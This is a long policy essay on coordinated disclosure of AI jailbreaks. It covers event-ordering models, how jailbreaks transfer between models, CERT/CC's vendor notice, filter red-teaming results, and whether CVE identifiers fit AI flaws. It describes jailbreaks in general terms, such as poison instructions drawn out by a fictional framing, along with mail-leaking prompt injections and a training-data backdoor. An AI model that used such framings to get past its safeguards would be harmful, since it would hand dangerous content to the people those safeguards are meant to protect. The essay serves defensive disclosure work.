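Other developers may not need the original prompts. If they learn that a chatbot gave poison instructions when a request was framed as fiction, they can write hundreds of such requests and test their own models. A developer whose model fails has enough information to start fixing it. If the model passes, the developer can't tell whether it is safe or the description was too vague, which would be a good reason to ask for the prompts.

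Removing dangerous details from a report takes skill. A summary with no quotations may still describe the trick well enough for an experienced attacker to rebuild it in an afternoon, while one as vague as "the model produced unsafe content" is useless. Before sharing a summary widely, the developer could give it to a tester who hasn't seen the original and time how long they take to recreate the attack. The developer shouldn't expect the reporter to do this work, especially if the reporter is a patient or a teacher with no security training.

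Tiered access requires somebody to decide who is trustworthy. Rules based on affiliation favor large companies and well-known universities, and may exclude a small developer whose model has the same flaw. Longpre and colleagues are similarly concerned that larger organizations will find it easier to connect their systems to machine-readable reports. It would be fairer to share the prompts with any organization that has an affected model and can store the report securely.

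Delayed release is most useful for methods. Once a developer has made a prompt ineffective, publishing it lets researchers study the attack and check the fix at less risk. The poison instructions will be just as dangerous in five years, so delay doesn't help with them. Delay also works poorly when several developers share the flaw and only one has fixed it, or when people have downloaded a vulnerable model. In those cases the developer could still publish the general type of failure on an agreed date and keep the working prompts private.

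Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting flaw reports in one place could attract attackers who want to exploit problems before developers fix them. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally, but copies remain in recipients' email accounts and databases. A popular recipient could end up with thousands of reports in a standard format, which an intruder could sort as easily as the staff can. Recipients can limit the damage by storing dangerous outputs separately and deleting them when they no longer need them.

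Recipients should also be chosen more carefully when a flaw is dangerous. FLARE-AI's automatic list of recipients can include coordinators and incident databases as well as developers, which is helpful for a report about a wrong drug dose but risky for one containing a working jailbreak. The form already asks whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. If the reporter answers yes, the software could by default send the full report only to the affected developer and offer everyone else a version without the dangerous details.

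## Do publicly known jailbreaks need coordination?

Keeping a report private achieves little if the same jailbreak is already on social media. In August 2025, two security companies announced that they had jailbroken GPT-5 a day after OpenAI released it, according to Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025). Such cases support an objection to coordinated disclosure that runs as follows:

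1. Coordination exists to give vendors time to prepare a fix before the public learns of a flaw.
2. People post many jailbreaks openly as soon as they find them.
3. Anyone who wants a new jailbreak can easily find one.
4. Coordination therefore gains nothing.

### What a public post gives up

A model of disclosure makes it possible to count what a public post costs. Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, reduce the history of a vulnerability to six events:

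- V: the vendor learns of the flaw.
- F: the vendor has a fix ready.
- D: the fix is in place on the affected systems.
- P: the public learns that the flaw exists.
- X: a working exploit becomes public. For a jailbreak, this is a prompt that works.
- A: attackers use the flaw.

Most of the 720 ways to order six events are impossible. A vendor can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, or deploy a fix that isn't ready. The model also assumes, for simplicity, that the public learns of a flaw as soon as an exploit for it is public, and that the vendor immediately learns whatever the public knows. These constraints leave 70 possible histories.

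The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) uses the model in its documentation. Its *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* lists 12 desirable orderings. Nine put each of V, F and D before each of P, X and A. In the other three, the public hears of the flaw before an exploit appears, and both happen before attacks. The next table follows from the full list of histories in CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD*.

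| What the public learns first | Orderings lost | Most that can still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the fix is in place | 0 | 12 |
| That the flaw exists | 3 | 9 |
| A working exploit | 7 | 5 |

Someone who posts a working jailbreak therefore gives up more than half of the orderings of events that coordination is meant to achieve, and the developer cannot restore them later. The remaining five all concern attacks. The developer can still learn of the jailbreak, prepare a fix and deploy it before anyone uses the prompt to cause harm.

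CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* estimates how often each ordering of events would occur by luck if every possible next event were equally likely. A fix would be in place before the public knew of the flaw in fewer than 4% of cases. If the first event is an exploit becoming public, the fix would be in place before attacks begin in one case in four. These figures are baselines for judging a vendor's skill, not forecasts. For a posted jailbreak, the real odds of the fix coming first are probably worse, because an attacker only has to copy some text.

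Some of the lost orderings matter less for a chatbot than for ordinary software. CERT/CC wants the public to hear of a flaw before an exploit appears, partly because system owners may have to install the fix. Users of a hosted chatbot don't have to install fixes. The difference between five and nine orderings is also less clear for jailbreaks, because a skilled reader can sometimes rebuild the prompt from a good description.

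The model covers the order of events but not the time between them, which is a serious limitation here. Suppose 100 people a day use a posted jailbreak to get poison instructions. If the developer hears of it early and blocks it after five days, people get the instructions 500 times. If the developer takes 30 days, people get them 3,000 times. Both cases count the same in the model because the first attack came before the fix in each.

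### Developers and businesses that miss the post

It is reasonable to assume that a single vendor whose staff follow the news knows about a public jailbreak. The assumption is less reasonable when the jailbreak works on several developers' models, because every one of them has to notice it. If six developers are affected and each independently has a 90% chance of noticing a post within a week, there is a 47% chance that at least one of them misses it.

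If a developer learns of the jailbreak only after attackers have used it, two of the 12 desirable orderings of events still hold. The public knew about the jailbreak before the attacks, and anyone looking for a working prompt could already find one. Neither helps the developer much. A timely warning could have preserved up to five of the orderings.

Developers can't count on each other for that warning, because recipients of reports don't pass them on by default, as Longpre and colleagues found.

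Software security teams already coordinate after a flaw has become public. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination* (2016), a draft from an international association of security teams, includes a case in which disclosure or exploitation comes before the vendor knows about the flaw. The purpose of coordination is therefore both to delay the news of a flaw and to make sure that everyone who has to act has heard it.

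Businesses that build products on someone else's model may be even less likely to see a post about a jailbreak. In early 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested consumer AI products and found that every one was open to some form of jailbreak, though the team had expected strong safeguards on top of the models' own. A pharmacy that runs a chatbot may have nobody who follows jailbreak research, and it may keep using an old version of the model after the developer has fixed the new one. The developer knows who its business customers are and can tell them to update.

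Some developers leave publicly known weaknesses unfixed. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that some used building blocks that a person could find on public forums and code repositories in about fifteen minutes. Every weakness belonged to a known class of attack for which other developers already had defenses. A private warning helps only if the developer is willing to act on it.

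### How often jailbreaks transfer

Warning other developers is most useful if their models share the flaw. *JailBound* (2026) tested this by developing attacks on one open model from the Chinese company Alibaba and trying them, without further adjustment, on models from other companies. On average across two sets of requests, they worked this often:

| Target model | Developer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
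| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 41% |
| Gemma 3 9B | Google | 44% |

Even the lowest rate would justify a short message, because a developer that received five such attacks could expect one to work on its own model.

Other tests also found large differences between developers. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) tried 40 attacks that had evolved against a single open model on closed models. Anthropic's Opus model refused 26 outright and its Sonnet model refused 25, while the OpenAI and Google models each refused between zero and four.

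Attacks that defeat a more robust model may transfer to other models more often than attacks that defeat a less robust one. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), prompt injections that hijacked an agent running GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that worked on the less robust DeepSeek-R1. If jailbreaks transfer similarly, the developer with the best defenses often receives the reports that its competitors most need.

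In tests on payment agents, by contrast, most successful attacks worked on only a few models. *APort Vault* (2026) ran 2,809 attacks against the same 14 models, trying to make each one send money without permission. Of the 83 attacks that succeeded at least once, 71 worked on only one or two models and none worked on more than five. (These figures leave out a test level at which the agent's instructions told it to comply.) A coordinator should therefore test which models an attack affects before alerting a dozen companies, or send them a description and let each test its own models.

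### CERT/CC's warning to seven companies

CERT/CC has tried this kind of coordination. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks that each worked on many companies' chatbots with almost the same wording. One affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the other affected seven. Two researchers had each reported one of the jailbreaks. SecurityWeek reported that one of them, Dave Kuszmar, had also found a jailbreak specific to ChatGPT, which CERT/CC handled as a separate case.

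CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8. It published the notice on April 25, so the companies had between 17 and 50 days to prepare. The notice explains the two techniques in general terms and contains no working prompts.

All seven companies therefore heard about the jailbreaks before CERT/CC told the public, which could not have happened if the researchers had posted them. The researchers also dealt with one organization instead of seven.

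It is harder to tell how many companies fixed the problem. CERT/CC wrote that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. But the notice includes a statement only from DeepSeek and lists the status of the other six companies as unknown. DeepSeek called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability, and promised to keep improving its protection. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as unaffected by the first jailbreak, even though its list of affected services includes DeepSeek. The list also includes Microsoft's Copilot, but the notice gives no notification date for Microsoft.

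CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" and thought the greater risk was that so many services were vulnerable to them. The case shows that a coordinator can reach competing developers within weeks. It would be better evidence that coordination helps if CERT/CC had retested each service and published how often the original prompts still worked.

### How long jailbreaks last

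Published jailbreaks do become less effective. *JailMeter* (2026) retested 11 methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell with newer models. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports on a single attack, which the researchers tested in May 2026, disclosed, and later tried on GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model. The attack was much less effective there than on the earlier models but still partly worked. The older attacks they compared it with either failed or did not get past OpenAI's filters.

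That result is consistent with disclosure helping, but doesn't prove that it does. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.6 Sol against the reported attack, or the model may have been better defended in general.

Newer versions can also be worse. The security startup SPLX, one of the companies that jailbroke GPT-5, found the older GPT-4o safer in several configurations, though SPLX sells AI security and so has an interest in such findings. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found a comparable setback in the security of code that models write. In three model families, the gap between working code and secure code widened in the middle version and then narrowed, so testing only the first and latest versions would have missed the setback.

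A new model may also have somewhat different weaknesses, even if its developer changes nothing on purpose. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small models built from 25 training datasets. They ran pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, three separate times on each dataset. They then gave each resulting model the same kind of safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order.

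| Finding on one model | Holds after new safety training | Holds after a new pretraining run |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt works at least nine times in ten | 75% | 61% |
| One of 91 attack templates is the most effective | 67% | 27% |

The data and safety method were the same in both columns. Chang and colleagues conclude that testers may need to run a new round of attacks after each new pretraining run. Their models had only a billion parameters, and larger ones may be more alike.

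These differences are a reason to rerun old jailbreaks on each new model, as Cattell and colleagues proposed. But a developer can rerun only the prompts it has on file. A report supplies them in a usable form, whereas a post may contain only a cropped screenshot, or its author may delete it before the next model is ready.

### How hard new universal jailbreaks are to find

New jailbreaks are easy to find for some models and very hard to find for others. FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker using its automated tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, finding one that worked across every domain tested cost $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6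 Sol and put the likely cost above $14,000.

Those figures are for an attacker who makes little effort, and FAR.AI warns that an expert could find many more ways around the safeguards. Someone did find a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

Anthropic has published more detailed figures on the filters that protect its models. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) invited testers to get eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons past four successive versions of these filters. An answer counted if it was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards.

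| Version | Attempts | Attacks that answered more than five questions | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter reading prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The four complete attacks on the previous generation took testers an average of 27 hours each, and the one on the next version took 100 hours. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the production version without finding a complete attack.

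The last row is less conclusive than it looks. If the production version were no better than the previous generation, the expected number of attacks answering more than five questions in 198,000 attempts would be about 3.7, with roughly a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The zeros also apply only to testers in the program. Experts outside it found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage filter, although they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

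Government testers have also found that models have become harder to jailbreak but remain vulnerable. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for some types of request. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over multiple model generations, according to Computer Weekly. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, and in February 2026 it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such automation could make the hours of human effort in these studies a poor guide to how difficult jailbreaking will be in the future.

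A jailbreak report is more useful when jailbreaks are harder to find. Suppose an attacker picks techniques at random from a large pool in which 200 work. If the developer blocks one, the attacker needs only 0.5% more tries on average. If only two work, blocking one doubles the average number of tries. A single report can therefore help a well-defended model considerably, but it does little for a poorly defended one unless the developer uses it to block a whole class of attacks.

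The most useful jailbreaks may not be on social media. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounty program, UK and US government testers, and published research. Most came from experienced testers attacking safeguards in use. The researchers chose the sample, so it doesn't indicate what share of strong jailbreaks stays private, but it shows that some reach developers before the public.

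### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's case for a safe route

More finders might report jailbreaks to companies privately if they had a safe and reliable way to do so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers lack one, and that many publish on X because the alternative is an indefinite confidentiality agreement. If they are right, the number of public jailbreaks is partly a result of poor coordination, so it can't be a reason to abandon coordination.

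Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, has tried some of the existing reporting channels. In October 2025 he emailed SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, also tried Google's feedback button. They couldn't use it to describe a method or track their report, and they received no acknowledgment.

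Gleave, who has contacts at many developers, has found that they listen but dispute how serious a finding is and set their own timetable for fixing it. Developers also grade jailbreaks by their own criteria, which they often don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that developers stay quiet partly because they fear lawsuits, since a written record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence.

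Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. Google has argued that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. They disagree, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The evidence on how jailbreaks lose effectiveness supports the weaker claim that a developer can often make a reported jailbreak much less effective, which is enough to make early notice useful.

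Barton-Cooper and Gleave's preferred example is an Anthropic program for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic set it up after an alleged jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to the model days after its launch. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. The program doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to offer the same kind of program for chemical, biological and other dangerous jailbreaks.

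They ask developers for four changes now:

- confidentiality agreements that cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers warn governments and other affected developers, and describe their work publicly after a fix or a set period
- published criteria for severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert
- reporting channels that stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm
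- regular sharing of jailbreak data between developers, through an existing agreement at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body

For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. It would check who the reporters are, grade each jailbreak by a common standard, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the researcher publish, pay them a bounty funded by the developers, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long fixes took.

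Some of the gaps may be narrower than Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest. OpenAI had already made its private biology program permanent in July 2026, and they don't mention the open form for universal jailbreaks that Anthropic announced in 2025. A clearinghouse would also hold many dangerous reports in one place, which creates a risk of leaks, and it would depend on developers that have so far ignored reports. Still, publishing how long each developer takes to fix a jailbreak would put pressure on the slow ones, which a private email to a safety address can't do.

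The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI argued in September 2025 that bounty programs for safeguard bypasses could help in much the same way that vulnerability disclosure helps ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

### Which jailbreaks justify the effort

The objection holds for trivial jailbreaks. If a prompt makes a chatbot swear or repeat something from the first page of search results, an embargo protects nobody, and notifying eight companies wastes time. Many ready-made attacks also achieve little. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a set of attacks raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%, and three of the systems gave fewer unsafe answers to the attacks than to the plain requests.

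A dangerous jailbreak needs coordination only if it transfers to other companies' models. A universal jailbreak may work on only one company's model, in which case a private report to that company is enough. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter for people who run disclosure programs, describes universal jailbreaks in leading models as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs", but this is true only of those that also transfer.

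| Jailbreak | Useful response |
|---|---|
| Trivial, public or not | Ordinary feedback, with no embargo |
| Dangerous and already public | Immediate notice to every affected developer, and from them to businesses using their models |
| Dangerous, new and limited to one developer | Private report to that developer, with an agreed publication date |
| Dangerous, new and transferable | Simultaneous private notice to all affected developers, with one publication date |

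A dangerous jailbreak that is already public should be reported quickly, because there is nothing left to keep secret. The sender can include the link and list the models on which the prompt worked, and the recipient can test it the same day. If the poison play is circulating online and three developers have missed it, a short message to each could let them fix the flaw before most attackers have tried their models.

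## Does it weaken the meaning of a security vulnerability?

When CERT/CC warned seven companies about two shared jailbreaks, it published the notice in the same series as its notes on software bugs, and the title called the chatbots "vulnerable". Some security practitioners object to that usage. They call the problem dilution, and their complaint combines three claims:

- Meaning: if any bad output is a vulnerability, the word no longer tells defenders what to patch.
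- Resources: reports about behavior compete with security reports for the same staff and databases.
- Obligations: laws and contracts attach duties to vulnerabilities, and a wider meaning would stretch those duties.

The claims need separate answers, because using a different word for model behavior might protect the meaning of "vulnerability" and limit the legal duties, but it would not save any staff time.

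### What a CVE identifier is for

A CVE identifier is a shared name for one weakness in one product. If a scanning program finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server on a company's network, it can match that version to CVE-2017-9788, so the company knows to install a newer one. This example comes from *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), in which CERT/CC researchers study what would happen if machine learning flaws had such identifiers. They observe that CVE identifiers determine what security teams work on more than the vulnerabilities themselves do.

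Suppose a hospital's scanner lists 40 critical entries, and staff can close each one by installing an update. The scanner's catalog then gains 60 entries for jailbreaks of a chatbot the hospital uses, and no update is available for any of them. Staff can now act on only 40% of the list. The other 60 entries stay on the list and make it harder to notice a new entry that matters.

Those 60 entries might even rank first. Security teams often sort vulnerabilities by CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10 based on the reasonable worst case. Spring and colleagues tried to score a weakness described in a CERT/CC notice. It affects classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step, and lets an attacker craft inputs that the classifier mislabels. Because such a model might steer a car, the worst case was a crash, and the weakness scored 10. The researchers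 doubted that result and suspected that the scale was unsuitable.

The weakness seemed to qualify for an identifier under the CVE rules of the time. Several people at CERT/CC nevertheless thought it belonged in a list of general weakness types, because nobody owns gradient descent and not every trained model takes input from strangers. Many organizations also require prompt fixes for anything with a CVE identifier, and this weakness had no direct fix. Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation, but they pointed out that if trained models received identifiers for weaknesses of this kind, every released machine learning system would have open entries.

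Many flaw reports also describe something too narrow or too broad for the catalog. CVE identifiers are not assigned to individual instances of a vulnerability or to whole categories, according to the slides for *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, a later talk by Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021). A screenshot of a chatbot giving one wrong drug dose resembles an instance, while the tendency of chatbots to answer forbidden requests framed as fiction is closer to a category.

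### Testing a jailbreak, a mail leak and a biased score

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should have a CVE identifier. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property? And would an identifier help users find and fix a problem in this particular model, instead of restating an attack that works on all models? NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no, and warns that labeling these cases model vulnerabilities "dilutes the purpose of CVEs". It makes one exception, for a model whose training data someone has deliberately poisoned to plant a hidden trigger, because people can track the specific poisoned file.

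The next table applies similar reasoning to the kinds of flaw that broad programs would accept.

| Flaw | Security property broken | What a customer could do after reading the entry | Would a CVE identifier make sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted chatbot writes poison instructions into a play | None clearly | Very little | Rarely |
| A prompt injection leaks mail through software the customer installed | Confidentiality | Install the fixed version | Yes |
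| The same injection works on an assistant that the vendor hosts | Confidentiality | Disconnect the mailbox until the vendor fixes it | Possibly, but vendors may not assign one |
| A hiring model underrates women | None | Stop using the scores | No, though a public notice would help |

The CVE Program set up a working group on AI in August 2024, and its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) show that guidance was still in draft the following January. According to Keller's *No CVE, no problem?*, a post for the security company Zafran, the group's early view was that prompt injections generally should not get identifiers if they merely get past a detector, but can if they expose personal data or cause another classic weakness. By that standard, the poison play jailbreak would not qualify for an identifier.

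Fooling a model that does a security job, however, can itself be a breach. A flaw in Apple's Face ID, which unlocks a phone by recognizing its owner, received an identifier, and Apple fixed it by improving the underlying models. Identifiers have been assigned inconsistently, though. Cattell and colleagues mention one for a weakness in Proofpoint's email security product, but a way around Cylance's malware detector received only a notice from CERT/CC.

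Prompt injections that expose private data already have CVE identifiers. One concerns GitLab, a code-storage platform, where an attacker could use a prompt injection to read a private discussion. Its entry in *Common Weakness Enumeration*, hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, lists the affected versions from 16.0 up to the fixed releases. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* has a 2026 entry in the same category for a flaw in an Amazon package of tools for AI agents, which users can fix by upgrading. Both entries serve the catalog's purpose, even though the attacks rely on a model obeying text it should ignore.

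NVIDIA would assign these identifiers to the application. It compares attacks on models to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database through something like a search box. The database works as designed, and the application is at fault for passing the commands on. But nobody can stop a model from following hidden instructions as reliably as programmers can keep commands out of a database query.

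The CVE rules that Spring and colleagues examined offer a way to decide such cases. If developers can use a shared component securely, each product that fails to do so gets its own identifier; otherwise, the component gets a single identifier that covers every product built on it. An application can limit the damage from a prompt injection, for example by asking the user before it sends mail, which is a good reason to assign the identifier to the application. If no such limit worked, it would make more sense to assign the identifier to the model.

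A vendor may also decline to assign a CVE identifier to an obvious vulnerability. OpenAI generally assigns identifiers to problems in software it distributes but not to problems on its own servers. A prompt injection that made its hosted assistant leak email would probably have no identifier, even though it broke confidentiality. The lack of an identifier therefore isn't evidence that a problem is unimportant or falls outside security.

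Spring and colleagues left fairness out of their study because people do not usually treat it as a security question. An employer would still want to know that one version of a hiring model underrates women. Cattell and colleagues proposed a separate public catalog for such cases, called Common Flaws and Exposures, a name modeled on CVE.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, has criticized AI researchers for mixing safety and security terms that other engineers keep apart. Security work protects a system from attackers, while safety work protects people from harm the system may cause without any attack. The difference affects what staff do with a report. They look for the attacker's way in when handling the mail leak, but for the hiring model they measure errors across many applicants and ask whether employers should use the tool at all. Staff who treated the biased scores as a security vulnerability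 might waste time looking for an attacker who doesn't exist.

This is a good argument for labeling the two problems differently. It doesn't justify turning the second report away.

### Competition for staff and databases

The CVE catalog is already growing quickly. It gained 48,171 entries in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). In February 2026, FIRST forecast a record 50,000 for the year, and Jerry Gamblin, then an engineer at Cisco, later forecast 70,135.

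At Gamblin's figure, the catalog would grow by about 190 entries a day. Spring and colleagues estimated in 2020 that identifiers for trained models would add no more than several hundred entries a year, which is a few days' growth at that rate. The catalog could absorb that many, though not an entry for every prompt that works. It doesn't list individual instances of software bugs either.

Staff time is scarcer. In July, the CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI and vulnerability discovery, for which more than 700 people registered. Participants described sharp increases in workload that they would struggle to sustain, with only limited relief from automation. Organizations that assign identifiers when no one else is responsible risked backlogs, partly because they depend on overloaded vendors to confirm findings.

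The participants' experience shows that many security teams have little time to spare for a second kind of report. It doesn't show that reports about model behavior caused the strain, because the participants were describing reports about software. Gamblin himself told the forum not to panic about the rising number of CVE entries. He argued that CVE is a naming system and that only a small fraction of its entries need urgent action.

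The time a security team spends on behavior reports depends largely on how quickly staff redirect them. Suppose the team receives 300 such reports a month by mistake. Staff would spend 25 hours a month if they passed each one on within five minutes, but 300 hours, nearly two full-time jobs, if they investigated each for an hour first.

A statistician or chemist who checks a report about model behavior would not otherwise be looking for security bugs. Their departments may still compete with the security team for the same budget, and a company that opens a broad program without hiring anyone will probably use its security engineers' time to review the reports.

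### Duties that come with the word

A CVE identifier can create work for people who had no part in assigning it. Spring and colleagues explain that when US government rules require federal civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database. The database accepts only problems with a CVE identifier. If the poison play had one, an agency that used the chatbot might have a duty to fix something that only the developer can change.

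Regulators are trying to make such duties more selective. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA has issued a directive that tells federal agencies how to prioritize vulnerabilities, and has urged private organizations to follow it too. Cerkovnik, a CISA official, said at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026 that not all vulnerabilities matter. Prioritizing would reduce the burden of a wider definition, but someone would still have to judge each new entry.

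The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software and connected devices to have a process for coordinated disclosure. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. From September 2026, the Act requires a manufacturer that learns that a vulnerability is being actively exploited to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours.

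The biased hiring model seems to fall outside this definition because it can cause harm without anyone exploiting anything. A prompt injection that leaks mail from a covered product meets the definition. Lawyers could argue about the poison play, since someone exploits a weakness but the product and its data stay intact. Security practitioners have good reason to resist a reading broad enough to count every jailbreak, because a developer might then have to send a separate early warning for each new technique that people were using.

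The European standard ETSI EN 304 223, published in late 2025, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. *Europe's New AI Security Standard* (Woolslayer, 2026) describes its mandatory "shall" requirements and recommended "should" practices. Organizations that develop or operate AI systems must publish a clear vulnerability disclosure policy. Developers should expect to provide patches where possible, notify the operators of affected systems, and plan for models that are hard to update. The standard is not legally binding, but Woolslayer, who works for HackerOne, expects it to influence regulators, audits and purchasing.

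The words "where possible" make this duty easier to apply to AI than a rule that assumes every vulnerability has a patch. The standard also covers some model behavior, such as outputs that reveal sensitive training data and responses that give users unintended control, which it lists as examples of risks to test for. But those are security risks, and a developer could meet the standard without accepting a report about biased hiring scores.

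Companies can limit their contractual duties by defining "vulnerability" in the contract. A vendor that promises to fix all vulnerabilities within 30 days could find that impossible if a customer counts every jailbreak as one. The contract could instead require the vendor to fix any flaw that breaks confidentiality, integrity or availability within 30 days, and to provide a written assessment of any other flaw in the same period.

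Developers also need to watch their own wording. Under the CVE rules that Spring and colleagues quote, a problem must count as a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one, whatever anyone else thinks. Yet OpenAI's policy on CVE identifiers calls jailbreaks and hallucinations "AI model safety vulnerabilities" in the same sentence that excludes them. The exclusion makes OpenAI's intention clear, but calling these problems vulnerabilities is what critics who worry about diluting the term want to avoid.

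### Whether "flaw" keeps the terms apart

Supporters of broad scope already have a separate word, "flaw", which Cattell and colleagues introduced partly because many reports of bias do not meet the accepted definition of a vulnerability. A program that takes reports of flaws doesn't need to give them CVE identifiers, CVSS scores or patching deadlines, so using the separate word resolves much of the concern that broad scope weakens the meaning of "vulnerability".

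In practice, the terms "flaw" and "vulnerability" still overlap. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviors that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. FLARE-AI defines a flaw in much the same way, and because it uses "vulnerability" loosely, a jailbreak may reach a security team under that label. The Cyber Resilience Act uses "flaw" in its definition of a vulnerability, so a company can't escape a legal duty just by renaming the problem.

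A reporting form could avoid some of this confusion by asking reporters what happened instead of having them choose a label. A reporter can say whether someone saw private data, changed a file or took a service offline. Security staff can then decide whether the report describes a vulnerability and whether it should have a CVE identifier.

Separate programs can also pass reports to each other. The security team would take the mail leak, the safety team would take the biased scores, and each would forward any report meant for the other. But a report can easily get lost if each team assumes that the other has accepted it. The team that first receives a report should therefore remain responsible for it until the other confirms that it has taken over, and the reporter should be able to follow the case under one reference number.

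People who work on disclosure disagree about how closely the AI and security fields should cooperate. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, McIlvenny, whose institute is home to CERT/CC, urges AI researchers to enter the security field, learn from it and change what needs changing. McIlvenny describes FLARE-AI as a place to learn how AI flaws fit into coordinated disclosure. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* also calls for closer links between existing vulnerability-sharing systems and efforts to catalog AI risks.

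### "Mind the Gap" and the limits of existing processes

Passing reports to a security program helps only if that program can handle them. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues argue in *Position: Mind the Gap* that adapting existing processes is "doomed to fail" even for reports of attacks on AI systems. They cite research that found AI vulnerabilities fundamentally different from ordinary ones, including a 2024 CERT/CC report on lessons from coordinating AI cases.

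They identify seven differences. The first three make it harder to say what a report is about:

- Companies often keep models and training data secret, so an outsider may be unable to reproduce or share the evidence.
- The same weakness affects many kinds of model, so finding it in one more model adds little.
- Attacks can vary with every input, which could produce far more incidents than a software bug does.

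Three features of AI flaws make reports of them harder to act on. Defenses for large models are immature. Investigators may be unable to prove whether the cause lies in the data, the reused model weights or the code. The importance of an error also depends on the application. A vision model that confuses red with green matters much more in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout. AI attacks and ordinary attacks can also have the same result, since a thief can steal a model either by copying its file or by rebuilding it from its answers.

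Several of the proposed remedies are practical. Reports would focus on which weaknesses attackers actually use, because experts already know that nearly every model has weaknesses. Organizations would collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, giving developers time to adapt. If a company couldn't reveal its model, an independent body could confirm that the same attack worked on a substitute model.

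Bieringer and colleagues also reject using existing AI harm forms. None of the 29 fields in the OECD's common format covers who carried out an attack or what the attacker was able to do. A form designed only for biased scores would therefore collect too little about a hijacked agent, and a security form would collect too little about the applicants whom the hiring model underrated. A shared form needs separate follow-up questions for each kind of flaw.

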